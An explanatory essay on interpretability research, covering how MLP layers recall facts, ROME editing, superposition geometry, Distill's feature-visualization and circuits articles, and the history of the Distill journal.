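1. The up-projection matrix multiplies the vector, and the layer adds a bias to each result. Every row of the matrix gives one neuron's weighted sum. Sanderson supposes that the first row is the Michael direction plus the Jordan direction, and that its bias is −1.
2. ReLU replaces negative sums with zero.
3. The down-projection matrix turns the activations into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. In the example, the first column, which is the first neuron's contribution, is the basketball direction.

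| Name in the text | Michael | Jordan | Sum with bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Alexis Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| neither name | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

The neuron works as an AND gate, adding the basketball direction to the vector only for the full name Michael Jordan. Without the bias and ReLU, the vector for Michael Phelps would get half as much of that direction as the one for Michael Jordan. The column that adds the basketball direction could also include directions for the Chicago Bulls and the number 23.

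The gate needs both names to have a strength of exactly 1. Sanderson says he ignores what a dot product above 1 would mean, but it matters. If a vector has a strength of 2 along Michael and 0 along Jordan, the sum is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, and the neuron adds as much of the basketball direction to the swimmer's vector as to Michael Jordan's. If both names have a strength of 0.5, the sum is 0 and Michael Jordan's vector gets none. A bias of −2 would fix the first error, but then the full name at normal strength would no longer activate the neuron.

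Many models use GELU, a smoother version of ReLU, which would change the values in the table to 0.84 for the full name, 0 for one name and −0.16 for neither. This neuron would then subtract a little of the basketball direction from the vectors of nearly all other tokens.

### Two thirds of the parameters

Each MLP layer in GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons, four times the 12,288 numbers in a token's vector. The up-projection therefore has 49,152 × 12,288 = 603,979,776 parameters, as many as all 96 heads of an attention layer. The down-projection has the same number, so one MLP layer has about 1.2 billion parameters. The count below ignores biases, which add only 61,440 parameters per layer.

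| Part of GPT-3 | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 617,558,016 | 0.35% |
| 96 attention layers | 57,982,058,496 | 33.1% |
| 96 MLP layers | 115,964,116,992 | 66.2% |
| Unembedding (turns the last vector into scores for the next token) | 617,558,016 | 0.35% |
| Total | 175,181,291,520 | 100% |

The MLP layers have the most room for facts, but their parameter count doesn't show that they store facts. Sanderson cites research at Google DeepMind for the claim that they do.

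### The gate in a real model

The research is *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of five posts that also uses Michael Jordan as its example. It examines how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls which sport each of 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players played.

The researchers found three stages. The earliest attention layers combine the parts of the name at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn these into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. Later attention heads then move the sport to the end of the prompt. When the researchers kept only the first two stages and added a linear classifier, the reduced model named the right sport for 86 percent of a filtered set of athletes. Sanderson's assumption about the attention layer and his direction for the sport therefore fit this model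 well.

The one-neuron gate does not fit the evidence. In the third post, Google DeepMind's researchers gave the lesson's formula, ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1), as the simplest way to compute an AND. They then tested a more flexible version, in which many neurons each compute such a gate and each athlete uses several of them. If this were right, the five MLP layers would work independently. But when the researchers cut the connections between the layers, performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from layer 2.

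They also collected nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan. In Sanderson's design, one neuron's column could hold all nine, so disabling that neuron should damage them all. The team disabled the neurons one at a time and found almost no correlation between the effects on different facts. The only moderate correlation was between two facts that are both years, his NBA draft year and the year of an Olympics.

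Their third test measures where the AND happens. It takes a neuron's value for Michael Jordan, subtracts its values for a Michael with another surname and a Jordan with another first name, and adds its value for a name with neither part. For the neuron in the lesson, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 after ReLU and 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0 before it, so ReLU creates the whole effect. In Pythia, among the neurons that acted directly on one of the heads that extract the sport, the activation function typically created only about 23 percent of the effect. Earlier layers had already combined the names. The researchers warn that this experiment involved many subjective choices, but the other two tests support the same conclusion.

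One neuron also cannot easily recognize several athletes. Suppose a basketball neuron fires when its sum passes a threshold, and each name adds a fixed amount to that sum. If the neuron fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, the amounts for the four names total more than twice the threshold. Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan are made of the same four names, so the neuron must also fire for at least one of them. To avoid this, earlier layers could turn each full name into a new vector unrelated to its parts, and later layers could look up the sport. The team calls this "hash and lookup". It found the strict version false, because the sport could already be partly read from the layers that were supposed to do the hashing, but a looser version may be partly true.

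Some individual neurons were meaningful. One neuron in layer 5 was more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport 89 percent of the time, and the model was noticeably worse at predicting baseball players' sport without it. The neuron responds to a sport rather than a person, though, and on Wikipedia it also fired on the word "External" in "External Links".

Nanda and colleagues stopped after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work without explaining how the MLP layers look up an athlete's sport. They came to doubt that there is much to explain. Knowing Tim Duncan's sport doesn't help with George Brett's, so the network has to memorise each athlete separately, and nothing in training pushes it to store these facts in a readable way. They advise treating these layers as a black box and studying how later layers use the result. They studied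 only athletes in one model, so models may handle other kinds of facts differently.

After the example, Sanderson tells readers that single neurons very rarely represent a clean concept like Michael Jordan. He describes the posts as partial results but doesn't mention that their authors had tested a version of his gate and rejected it.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Independent research supports the broader claim that MLP layers recall facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a method called causal tracing, running GPT-2 XL three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. The second added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from giving the correct answer. The third repeated the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the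 normal run. If "Seattle" became likely again, that vector carried important information.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of these points. At that token, restoring the output of an MLP layer recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of an attention layer recovered only 1.6. This matches the lesson, in which the MLP layer acts on the vector at "Jordan".

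Meng and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts by changing the down-projection of one middle layer. In Sanderson's network this would be easy, since replacing the basketball column with a baseball column changes Michael Jordan's sport and nothing else. In a real model, a name activates many neurons that other names also activate. If k is the list of activations for the name, W the matrix and v the desired output, the simplest edit adds (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k) to W. The name then produces v. But the output for another name with activations x also changes, by the fraction (k·x) / (k·k) of the same change. For k = (1, 1, 0) and x = (0, 1, 1), that fraction is half. Meng and colleagues reduce this spillover by using statistics about the activations that ordinary text produces.

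Their method, ROME, worked well on 7,500 false facts, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The edited model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4 percent of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before the edit. An older method that edits the weights of individual "knowledge neurons" barely worked. It made the false answer more probable in 28.7 percent of cases, compared with 22.2 percent with no edit.

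The success of the edits does not confirm that tracing found where the model keeps its facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing results for each of 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Tracing often pointed to layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that Meng's group edited. Yet ROME achieved 99 percent of the possible improvement at layer 6, and over 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last.

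The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result for the individual fact raised this to 94.8 percent. At layer 6 the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact, and tracing never added more than about 3 percentage points.

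They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. In the lesson's terms, suppose the old neuron still adds basketball with a strength of 1 and an edit elsewhere adds baseball with a strength of 3. The model answers "baseball", although the parameters for basketball haven't changed. Nanda similarly wrote in a comment under *Fact Finding* that ROME inserts "louder facts" that drown out the old ones. So a developer who edits a model to remove dangerous knowledge can't conclude from its changed answers that the knowledge is gone.

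Hase and colleagues think tracing is useful for a different question, which is where the vectors carry the information as the model runs. They still credit it with showing that the last token of the subject is important. Their experiments cover only two fairly small models and short prompts about simple relations.

### Superposition and the faulty demonstration

The lesson uses superposition to explain why neurons rarely have one clean meaning. A space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 perpendicular directions. If the angles between directions can instead range from, say, 85 to 95 degrees, far more directions fit, and by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A feature would then appear as a pattern across many neurons instead of a single active one.

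For the video, Sanderson demonstrated this with a short program that started with 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions and gradually nudged them closer to perpendicular. The final plot seemed to put every angle between 89 and 91 degrees. The written version corrects this error. The program barely penalised pairs with dot products near 1 or −1, which were hard to see at the edges of the plot. Sanderson now thinks the result is impossible, although his correction mentions 100,000 vectors where the demonstration had 10,000.

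It is impossible for 10,000 too. The proof, known as the Welch bound, needs only sums of squares:

1. Write the vectors as the rows of a table with 10,000 rows and 100 columns. Each vector has length 1, so the squares of all the entries add up to 10,000.
2. For every pair of columns, multiply the two entries in each row and add up the products. This gives a 100 × 100 table. Its diagonal contains the sum of squares of each column, and these 100 numbers add up to 10,000. Their own squares add up to at least 100 × 100² = 1,000,000, which happens when they are all equal.
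3. The squares of all the entries in this small table have the same total as the squared dot products of all 10,000 × 10,000 pairs of vectors. That total is therefore at least 1,000,000.
4. Pairing each vector with itself accounts for 10,000. The remaining 99,990,000 pairs have to share at least 990,000, an average of 0.0099.

At least one pair must have a squared dot product no smaller than this average, so the absolute value of its dot product is at least √0.0099 ≈ 0.0995. The angle between those two vectors is therefore at most 84.3 degrees or at least 95.7 degrees. For N vectors in d dimensions, the average squared dot product is at least (N − d) / (d(N − 1)).

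Random unit vectors in 100 dimensions already have an average squared dot product of about 0.01, so the program could do little except redistribute the total among pairs. Even if most pairs end up between 89 and 91 degrees, at least 480,000 of the 50 million must lie outside that range. For example, the vectors could lie along 100 perpendicular axes, with 100 vectors on each.

To keep every pair between 89 and 91 degrees, the average squared dot product can't exceed cos²(89°) ≈ 0.000305. By the formula, 100 dimensions then allow at most 103 vectors, only three more than with exact right angles. Fitting 10,000 vectors takes at least about 2,470 dimensions, and the true requirement may be much higher. If the vectors were chosen at random, it would take roughly 100,000 dimensions to expect a set of 10,000 with no pair outside that range.

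### What survives

The exponential growth is real, but it depends on a looser tolerance and many more dimensions than the demonstration had. At 85 to 95 degrees, the formula allows no more than 412 vectors in 100 dimensions. For GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions, Sanderson quotes a viewer, Nick Yoder, who estimates well over 40 billion. A rough calculation supports this estimate. The angle between two random directions in that space falls outside the range with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²², and 40 billion vectors form 8 × 10²⁰ pairs. A random set of this size would therefore have about 0.3 pairs outside the range on average, and most such sets would have none.

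A model may have room for billions of directions without being able to use them all at once. Suppose six unrelated features of strength 1 are active, each 85 degrees from both the Michael and the Jordan direction. Each adds 2 × 0.087 ≈ 0.17 to the neuron's sum, so together they pass the threshold of 1 and activate the neuron even though neither name is present. Random directions in GPT-3 would interfere much less, and the interference would partly cancel out, but it would still grow with the number of active features. Nanda and colleagues point out that facts suit superposition because a model never has to recall the sports of Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth at the same token.

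Sanderson suggests that superposition might explain why larger models perform so well. Nanda's group shares the idea and calls it speculation. The geometry proves that enough directions exist, but not whether training finds them or how many AND gates a layer of neurons can compute with them.

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, recommends the video as an introduction and defends its basic picture. A matrix maps any direction to an output, whether or not the direction belongs to a single neuron, so its weights can still link "Michael Jordan" to "basketball". This is a good defence of the down-projection, which is linear, but it doesn't cover the gate, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. When the name is spread across many neurons, they have to compute the AND together, which the DeepMind group could not reconstruct. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding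 in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar idealised example, with one weight linking the Golden Gate Bridge to San Francisco, and likewise adds that features rarely match single neurons.

### Learned features and neurons

Sanderson recommends that viewers who want to learn more search for sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. A transcoder is similar but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Nanda and colleagues expected that a large enough sparse autoencoder might find a feature for Michael Jordan, but that finding it would not reveal how the model's parameters produce it.

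Research from 2026 suggests that single neurons are more useful for analyzing models than the lesson implies. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's calculations takes no more MLP neurons than sparse autoencoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many features in 13 published transcoders each nearly copied a single neuron. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, these near-copies accounted for 58 percent of feature activations in the smallest model and 83 percent in the largest.

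This doesn't support the idea of a Michael Jordan neuron. Such copies were almost absent from the early layers of the Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, and the lookup in Pythia also happened in early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested 1,500 two-word phrases, which have the same form as a full name. For each phrase, they picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, and looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The feature had fired on the phrase in 75.6 percent of cases and the neuron in almost none. Neurons did better in a model with mixture-of-experts layers, at 20.1 percent.

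Transcoder features that match no neuron varied considerably when researchers retrained the transcoder from different random starting values, and they followed the MLP layer's actual calculation less closely than the other features did. A clean "Michael Jordan" feature might therefore partly reflect the transcoder's starting values. Training a second transcoder and looking for the same feature is a sensible check before treating it as part of the model.

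## Distill's articles as an introduction to interpretability

Two articles in the online journal Distill, published in 2017 and 2020, showed newcomers that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a problem that partly motivated the development of sparse autoencoders. People still read both, along with a third article on how training works. *Learned Features*, a chapter of an interpretability textbook, refers readers to the 2017 article for more detail.

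Distill, which has since stopped publishing, produced interactive articles that were also peer-reviewed papers. The articles ended with links to the reviews, a record of corrections and often a statement of who had contributed what.

### Two sliders and a valley

*Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017) explains momentum, a common addition to gradient descent. The first figure has sliders for the step size α (also called the learning rate) and the momentum β, and the path to the minimum changes as the reader moves them.

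Plain gradient descent uses only the current gradient. With momentum, the computer also keeps a running total z of earlier gradients, shrinks it by the factor β at every step, and moves the parameters w along this total:

z ← βz + gradient

w ← w − αz

If β is 0, this is ordinary gradient descent. The cost 1.5x² + 0.5y², which served as the example for the digit network, has the gradient (3x, y). Starting at x = 1, y = 1 with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the first two steps are:

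| Step | Gradient | z | New (x, y) | Cost | Cost without momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (0.7, 0.9) | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 2 | (2.1, 0.9) | (4.8, 1.8) | (0.22, 0.72) | 0.33 | 0.69 |

The second step is much longer because z still contains most of the first gradient. Two steps later, x has overshot to −0.64 and the cost is back up to 0.65, while plain gradient descent has reached 0.30. Goh points out that momentum also creates oscillations of its own, which may surprise readers who know it only as a heavy ball rolling downhill and expect it to smooth the path.

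He then works out how large the learning rate α can be. On a bowl-shaped cost, each direction has its own steepness λ, here 3 for x and 1 for y, and a plain step multiplies the error in that direction by 1 − αλ. The error shrinks only if αλ is between 0 and 2, so α must be below 0.67 for both directions to shrink. This is why a learning rate of 1 raised the cost in the digit example. With momentum, αλ can be anywhere below 2 + 2β, so a learning rate of 1 would work for β = 0.9.

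Momentum helps most when the steepest direction is much steeper than the flattest. One of Goh's figures has directions with curvature λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1. With the best settings, each step eventually multiplies the error by about 0.98 without momentum and 0.82 with it. At those rates, reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 345 steps without momentum and about 35 with it.

Goh thanks an anonymous reviewer for finding two non-trivial mistakes in the manuscript, but a slip remains in a footnote. It gives the rate for the oscillating case as 2√β, although the formula above it leads to √β. Goh recommends values of β close to 1, but at β = 0.99 the footnote's rate would be 1.99 and the error would grow.

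Goh's article on momentum is still good teaching, because the mathematics has not changed. It mainly analyzes a bowl-shaped cost function, though, and a neural network's cost function has that shape at most locally. Training on random samples of the data also makes the gradient noisy. Near the end, Goh explains that more momentum makes the errors from this noise compound, which readers who stop after the first sliders will miss.

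### Finding the image that activates a neuron

Gradient descent changes the parameters to lower an error. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to maximize a chosen neuron's activation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the step as x ← x + η ∂f/∂x, where x is the image, f the activation and η the step size.

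Sanderson's nine-pixel edge detector is a simple test case. The gradient of its weighted sum with respect to the pixels is the weights themselves, 1 for the middle row and −0.5 for the other six pixels. In a grey patch where every pixel is 0.5, the sum is 0. One step of gradient ascent with η = 0.1 brightens the middle row to 0.6, darkens the rest to 0.45 and raises the sum to 0.45. After ten steps, with pixels kept between 0 and 1, the patch is a white line on black and the sum is 3, the maximum.

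Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert worked with GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They mostly maximised the activation of a whole channel, meaning all the neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image. Simple maximisation of a channel deep inside the network produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that the channel responds to strongly.

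"Feature Visualization" shows that optimizing an image to activate a neuron can fill it with high-frequency patterns. The cause isn't fully understood, but the article suggests that the way these networks skip across the image may contribute. Suppose a grid three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so it counts pixels 3 and 5 twice and pixels 2, 4 and 6 once. The gradient then tends to alternate between strong and weak, and repeated steps draw a checkerboard pattern into the image. The patterns also resemble adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a network misclassify them.

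The remedy is regularisation, which here means any constraint that keeps the image more natural. *Feature Visualization* compares three kinds:

- **Frequency penalties** discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, for example by blurring the image at every step. They remove noise, but also weaken real edges.
- **Transformation robustness** shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.
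- **Learned priors** use a second model, trained on real images, to keep the result realistic. These pictures look best, but it is hard to tell what came from the network and what came from the second model.

The three researchers combined shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling by up to 5 percent with a change of coordinates that gives coarse and fine patterns equal weight. The change of coordinates addresses the problem Goh describes, in which progress is slow because some directions are much steeper than others. Their explanation of these choices is the best part of the article for a beginner because it shows that each picture depends on the method as well as the neuron.

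Google Research's 2017 announcement of *Feature Visualization* describes a network that detects edges first, then textures, patterns and parts of objects. A similar account turned out to be false for Sanderson's digit network, but here there are pictures to support it. A single picture can still suggest the wrong feature. One neuron's picture in the article appears to show the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several pictures and forced them to differ, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. Photographs that activated the neuron confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

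### The three claims of "Zoom In"

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, asked what researchers would find if they studied the same network neuron by neuron. They made three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions in a layer's activations, and often to single neurons.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits, small parts of the network that researchers can study and understand.
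3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" calls its three main claims about neural networks speculative and compares them with three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which proved badly wrong. Distill likewise asked readers to treat the series of articles that followed as early-stage exploratory research.

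The best-supported example is a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own angle. The evidence consists of seven arguments:

| Argument | Result for the curve detectors |
|---|---|
| Optimised images | They reliably show curves |
| Photographs that activate the neuron | Strong activations go with curves at the expected angle |
| Artificial test images | Straight lines and sharp corners produce no strong response |
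| Rotation | As a photograph turns, one neuron falls silent and the next becomes active |
| Incoming weights | They form a readable procedure for detecting a curve |
| Use by later neurons | Circle and spiral detectors take them as input |
| Weights set by hand | They largely reproduce the original behaviour |

The fifth argument is that a curve detector's weights show how it detects curves, which may surprise people who have heard that networks are black boxes. The neuron takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer through a 5 × 5 grid of weights. The positive weights lie along a curve, so the neuron adds up evidence for short pieces of curve in the right places. Weights from detectors of the opposite orientation are negative.

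The car detector responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. In a made-up version, each of these has a weight of 1, a window or wheel in the wrong half has a weight of −1, and the bias is −1. An upright car gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. An overturned car gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, which ReLU turns into 0, and a house with upper windows and no wheels also gives 0.

In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature from one neuron over several that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues explain this by superposition. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear in the same photograph.

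Mixed neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are the main obstacle to reading circuits. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections. For unit 55 of the layer mixed4e, "Feature Visualization" (2017) lists cats, foxes and cars, while "Zoom In" (2020) lists cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The lists differ even though both articles study the same network and share Olah and Schubert as authors, so a list of a neuron's meanings depends partly on who is looking and at which pictures.

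### What people can predict from the pictures

A good explanation of a neuron should help someone predict its activation on a new image. In an experiment reported in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants saw either optimised images or photographs that strongly activated a channel, then chose which of two new images would activate it. They were right 82 percent of the time with the optimised images, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. With photographs, they were more accurate, faster and more confident.

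Zimmermann (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, gave participants the harder task of predicting how covering part of an image would change the activation. They scored 68 percent with optimised images, about the same with simpler aids, and 60 percent with no help. This weakens the argument in *Feature Visualization* that optimised images separate the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany them.

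*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports that single units did not become easier for people to interpret with larger models, more data, newer designs or other training methods. The experiments rest on the assumption that features line up with single units, so they don't show whether directions in activation space would have been easier to understand.

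### Pictures made to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can choose what its feature visualisations depict. In one example, a unit responds to feathers in photographs while its visualisation shows a donut. They took the network's existing feather and donut units and added a small classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by optimisation. The rest can be written with a large constant k:

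- B = ReLU(donut − k × classifier)
- C = ReLU(feather − k × (1 − classifier))
- A = B + C

For a photograph, the constant pushes B to zero, so A equals the feather activation. During optimisation, it pushes C to zero, so A equals the donut activation. Doing this to the whole last layer of Inception-V1 reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. A second method needs no classifier and relies on the fact that optimised images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do. It made all 512 units of one layer in another network produce nearly the same picture, without changing accuracy.

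This trick requires a dishonest developer, but the second experiment in *Don't trust your eyes* compared how an ordinary network, Inception-V1, processes optimised images and photographs. For most of the network, the activations for a "cat" visualisation were no more similar to those for cat photographs than to those for photographs of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third of the layers. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. That is a strong conclusion from a test of last-layer units in one network. However, the mismatch extends through the middle layers, where the car and dog parts should appear, so it can't be dismissed as a difference in fine texture.

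They also prove that knowing which images activate a unit most and least is not enough to predict its response to other images, unless one already knows a great deal about the unit. In the nine-pixel example, if the six outer weights were −0.1 instead of −0.5, optimisation would still produce the same white line on black. But an entirely white patch would now give 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 instead of 0, so the neuron would respond to bright areas almost as strongly as to lines.

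Geirhos and colleagues still consider the method useful for exploration, and they recommend combining it with photographs that activate the unit. Olah and colleagues had already done this in 2020, and had also based their argument on the incoming weights. Examining those weights would probably reveal the feather trick, because the classifier and the large constant would be visible in the circuit. The criticism therefore weakens the 2017 article, which gives readers mainly pictures as evidence, much more than it weakens the account of the curve detectors.

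Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tried to improve the pictures in *VITAL*. They adjusted the image until its activations in several layers were distributed as they are for real photographs, rather than maximising the activation. They then used a separate image model, CLIP, to classify the pictures. For ResNet50, a common vision network, CLIP correctly classified 6.7 percent of pictures made with the 2017 method, 66.6 percent of those made with VITAL and 69.1 percent of real photographs. In a study with 58 participants, people also found the new pictures easier to interpret. However, an image built to resemble photographs of a class will be recognisable partly for that reason. The 2017 article warned that strong regularisation makes images more realistic but risks including things that merely accompany the feature.

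Photographs can also mislead. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a search for images above some activation threshold tends to return many that only just pass it, so a small change of threshold can alter the feature's apparent meaning. They avoid the cutoff by weighting each natural image's probability by e^(βs), where s is the feature's activation and β sets how strongly to favor high activations. This makes strongly activating images more common but keeps weaker ones for comparison. For example, if 90 percent of images have an activation of 0, 9 percent of 1 and 1 percent of 3, then with β = 1 the shares become about 67, 18 and 15 percent.

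### Were the examples typical?

InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, and the articles discuss a few of them in detail. *Feature Visualization* states in a caption that the random directions shown were "hand-picked for interpretability". *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, states that many visualisations are not interpretable at all. A reader who has seen only the curve, car and dog's head examples may well believe that most of a network is as easy to interpret.

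Olah and colleagues encouraged that belief when they wrote that thousands of hours of study had convinced them that neurons, or sometimes other directions, are typically understandable, though they gave no count. However, the 2017 article came with an appendix showing every channel, and a later article in the Circuits series sorted all the neurons of the first five layers into groups, so a sceptical reader can look beyond the chosen examples. A random sample of neurons, with the share that independent judges could explain, would have been more convincing. The experiments with human participants come closest to providing this.

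### The claims after sparse features and circuit tracing

The part of the first claim that has held up best is that features are directions. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are used to find such directions, and Zhou and colleagues apply a transcoder to DINOv3, a recent vision model, because its single neurons mix several concepts. They also say that such methods have had limited use in vision so far. Neurons still matter, since many transcoder features nearly copy a single neuron. The word "fundamental" now looks doubtful, because some features depend on the transcoder's random starting values, and a fundamental unit of the network should not.

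The second claim is true of particular circuits, but researchers can't yet read a whole network this way. A curve circuit consists of InceptionV1's own weights, so it is the same for every photograph. To trace circuits in a language model, researchers often replace the MLP layers with transcoders and draw a graph of the features that contributed to one answer. Attention patterns change with the text, so the graph describes a single prompt. It also describes the transcoders instead of the original layers, although Arora and colleagues' work with MLP neurons suggests that the replacement isn't always necessary. Nanda's team found no readable circuit for the athlete lookup.

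Olah and colleagues called their evidence for the third claim anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and one other simple feature in four vision networks. Induction heads are better evidence, because Olsson and colleagues saw them form in many different language models. The claim is harder to test for sparse features, because two models can be compared only if the features found in each are stable.

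The 2017 method for making pictures and the list of four networks in support of universality are now mainly of historical interest. Newcomers can still learn a lot from the seven arguments, most of which also apply to a language model. Someone who finds a transcoder feature that seems to represent Michael Jordan can collect the texts that activate it, write new sentences about him and about other Michaels and Jordans, and check which later features use it. The last argument, setting the weights by hand, is the hardest to repeat, because nobody has yet worked out from a language model's weights how it recognises him.

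## Why Distill stopped publishing, and what interactive articles cost to make

Distill's sliders and clickable diagrams came out of a movement that started outside machine learning. Bret Victor, an interface designer, named the movement. In *Explorable Explanations*, Victor (2011) described an active reader who asks questions, tries alternatives and doubts the author, and complained that ordinary text gives such a reader nothing to work with. One of his examples covers a Californian proposal to add $18 to the annual car registration fee to pay for state parks. Readers can change the charge, and the sentences about the parks' budget and visitor numbers change with it. In another, readers who adjust an audio filter can discover that the formula for its cutoff frequency is only an approximation.

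The idea of interactive articles is older than Distill. Red Blob Games, Amit Patel's website of interactive tutorials, quotes a 2009 definition by computer scientist Alan Kay's team, who used the term "active essay" for a text combined with program code and live simulations.

In 2014, about twenty people met for a workshop on teaching with interactive models. *Explorable Explanations* (Case, 2014) reports that the participants recommended using interaction only where it works better than text or pictures, and teaching the parts of a system separately before combining them. Some had learned that too much freedom can confuse readers. Early users of *Earth: A Primer*, an interactive geology book, skimmed ahead and got lost. Case reports that they learned more once the book made them complete a task before moving on.

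Victor was unhappy with how his idea developed. In a 2016 note for his research lab, Dynamicland, he wrote that readers of teaching material stay passive however much they click, because the author presents the truth and they accept it. He suggested asking whether readers could learn something from the model that its author didn't know, and whether they could use it to argue against the author. In a 2024 postscript to his essay, he complained that the term now seems to mean any article with interactive pictures. He had wanted written arguments whose assumptions and calculations readers could edit, though he still recommended Distill.

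### A journal to win credit for explanation

Chris Olah and Shan Carter of Google Brain, Google's AI research group, launched Distill on 20 March 2017, after several months of publishing articles informally. Carter and Olah (2017), writing in *Distill*, named OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research among its supporters. They argued that existing journals could not publish interactive work, so its authors received no academic credit. Distill therefore had peer review, permanent article identifiers and a place in Google Scholar, like an ordinary journal. Nielsen (2017), a steering committee member writing in *Distill*, hoped that readers would one day do original research inside an article by changing its models and testing hypotheses. Andrej Karpathy, who later made the micrograd video, also joined the committee, according to OpenAI's short launch announcement, *Distill*.

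Olah also had a personal reason. On his blog, colah (2017), he wrote that his main contribution seemed to be explaining other people's discoveries, and that this often felt illegitimate in a field that rewards new results. He used the term "research debt" for the extra effort everyone else has to spend to keep up when researchers publish quickly and explain badly. Most of his articles had taken 50 to 200 hours, and people had read them more than two million times. He wanted a journal and a prize to make this kind of work a less risky career.

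Distill planned to award prizes of $10,000 every year for outstanding explanations, whether or not they had appeared in the journal. Olah and the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, each gave $25,000 to the initial fund of $125,000. The rest came from Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, and DeepMind. Open Philanthropy filed its grant under potential risks from advanced AI. One benefit it hoped for was a culture of fully understanding how machine learning systems work.

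Distill told authors on its submission page that an outstanding article often took 100 hours or more. Reviewers judged whether the article advanced discussion among researchers, communicated well and reported its results honestly. They worked on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the editors made the reviewers' comments public when the article appeared. Readers could raise problems after publication, and if an author ignored a serious one, the editors could display it in the article's margin.

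### Strains visible by 2018

In an August editorial, Distill (2018) reported more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper. Goh had found gaps in his own understanding while turning his account of momentum into a working figure. But the journal had published only twelve papers, and mentoring could take 20 to 80 hours for each. The editors were volunteers with research jobs. If all twelve papers needed that much help, the total would be 240 to 960 hours, or six to 24 full working weeks, not counting help with rejected articles.

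The editors also admitted that reviews had been slow and indecisive for some authors, because it was hard to coach an author and judge the article at the same time. Many people in the small community knew one another, so the editors often had to find someone independent to handle a submission. The prize had attracted 59 submissions, including lecture series many hours long that the editors did not know how to evaluate. They aimed to choose a winner by Thanksgiving but apparently never announced one.

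In response, they dropped the policy of mentoring authors and set rules for choosing independent editors. They also wanted a larger team, and Arvind Satyanarayan, a data visualisation specialist, was the first to join.

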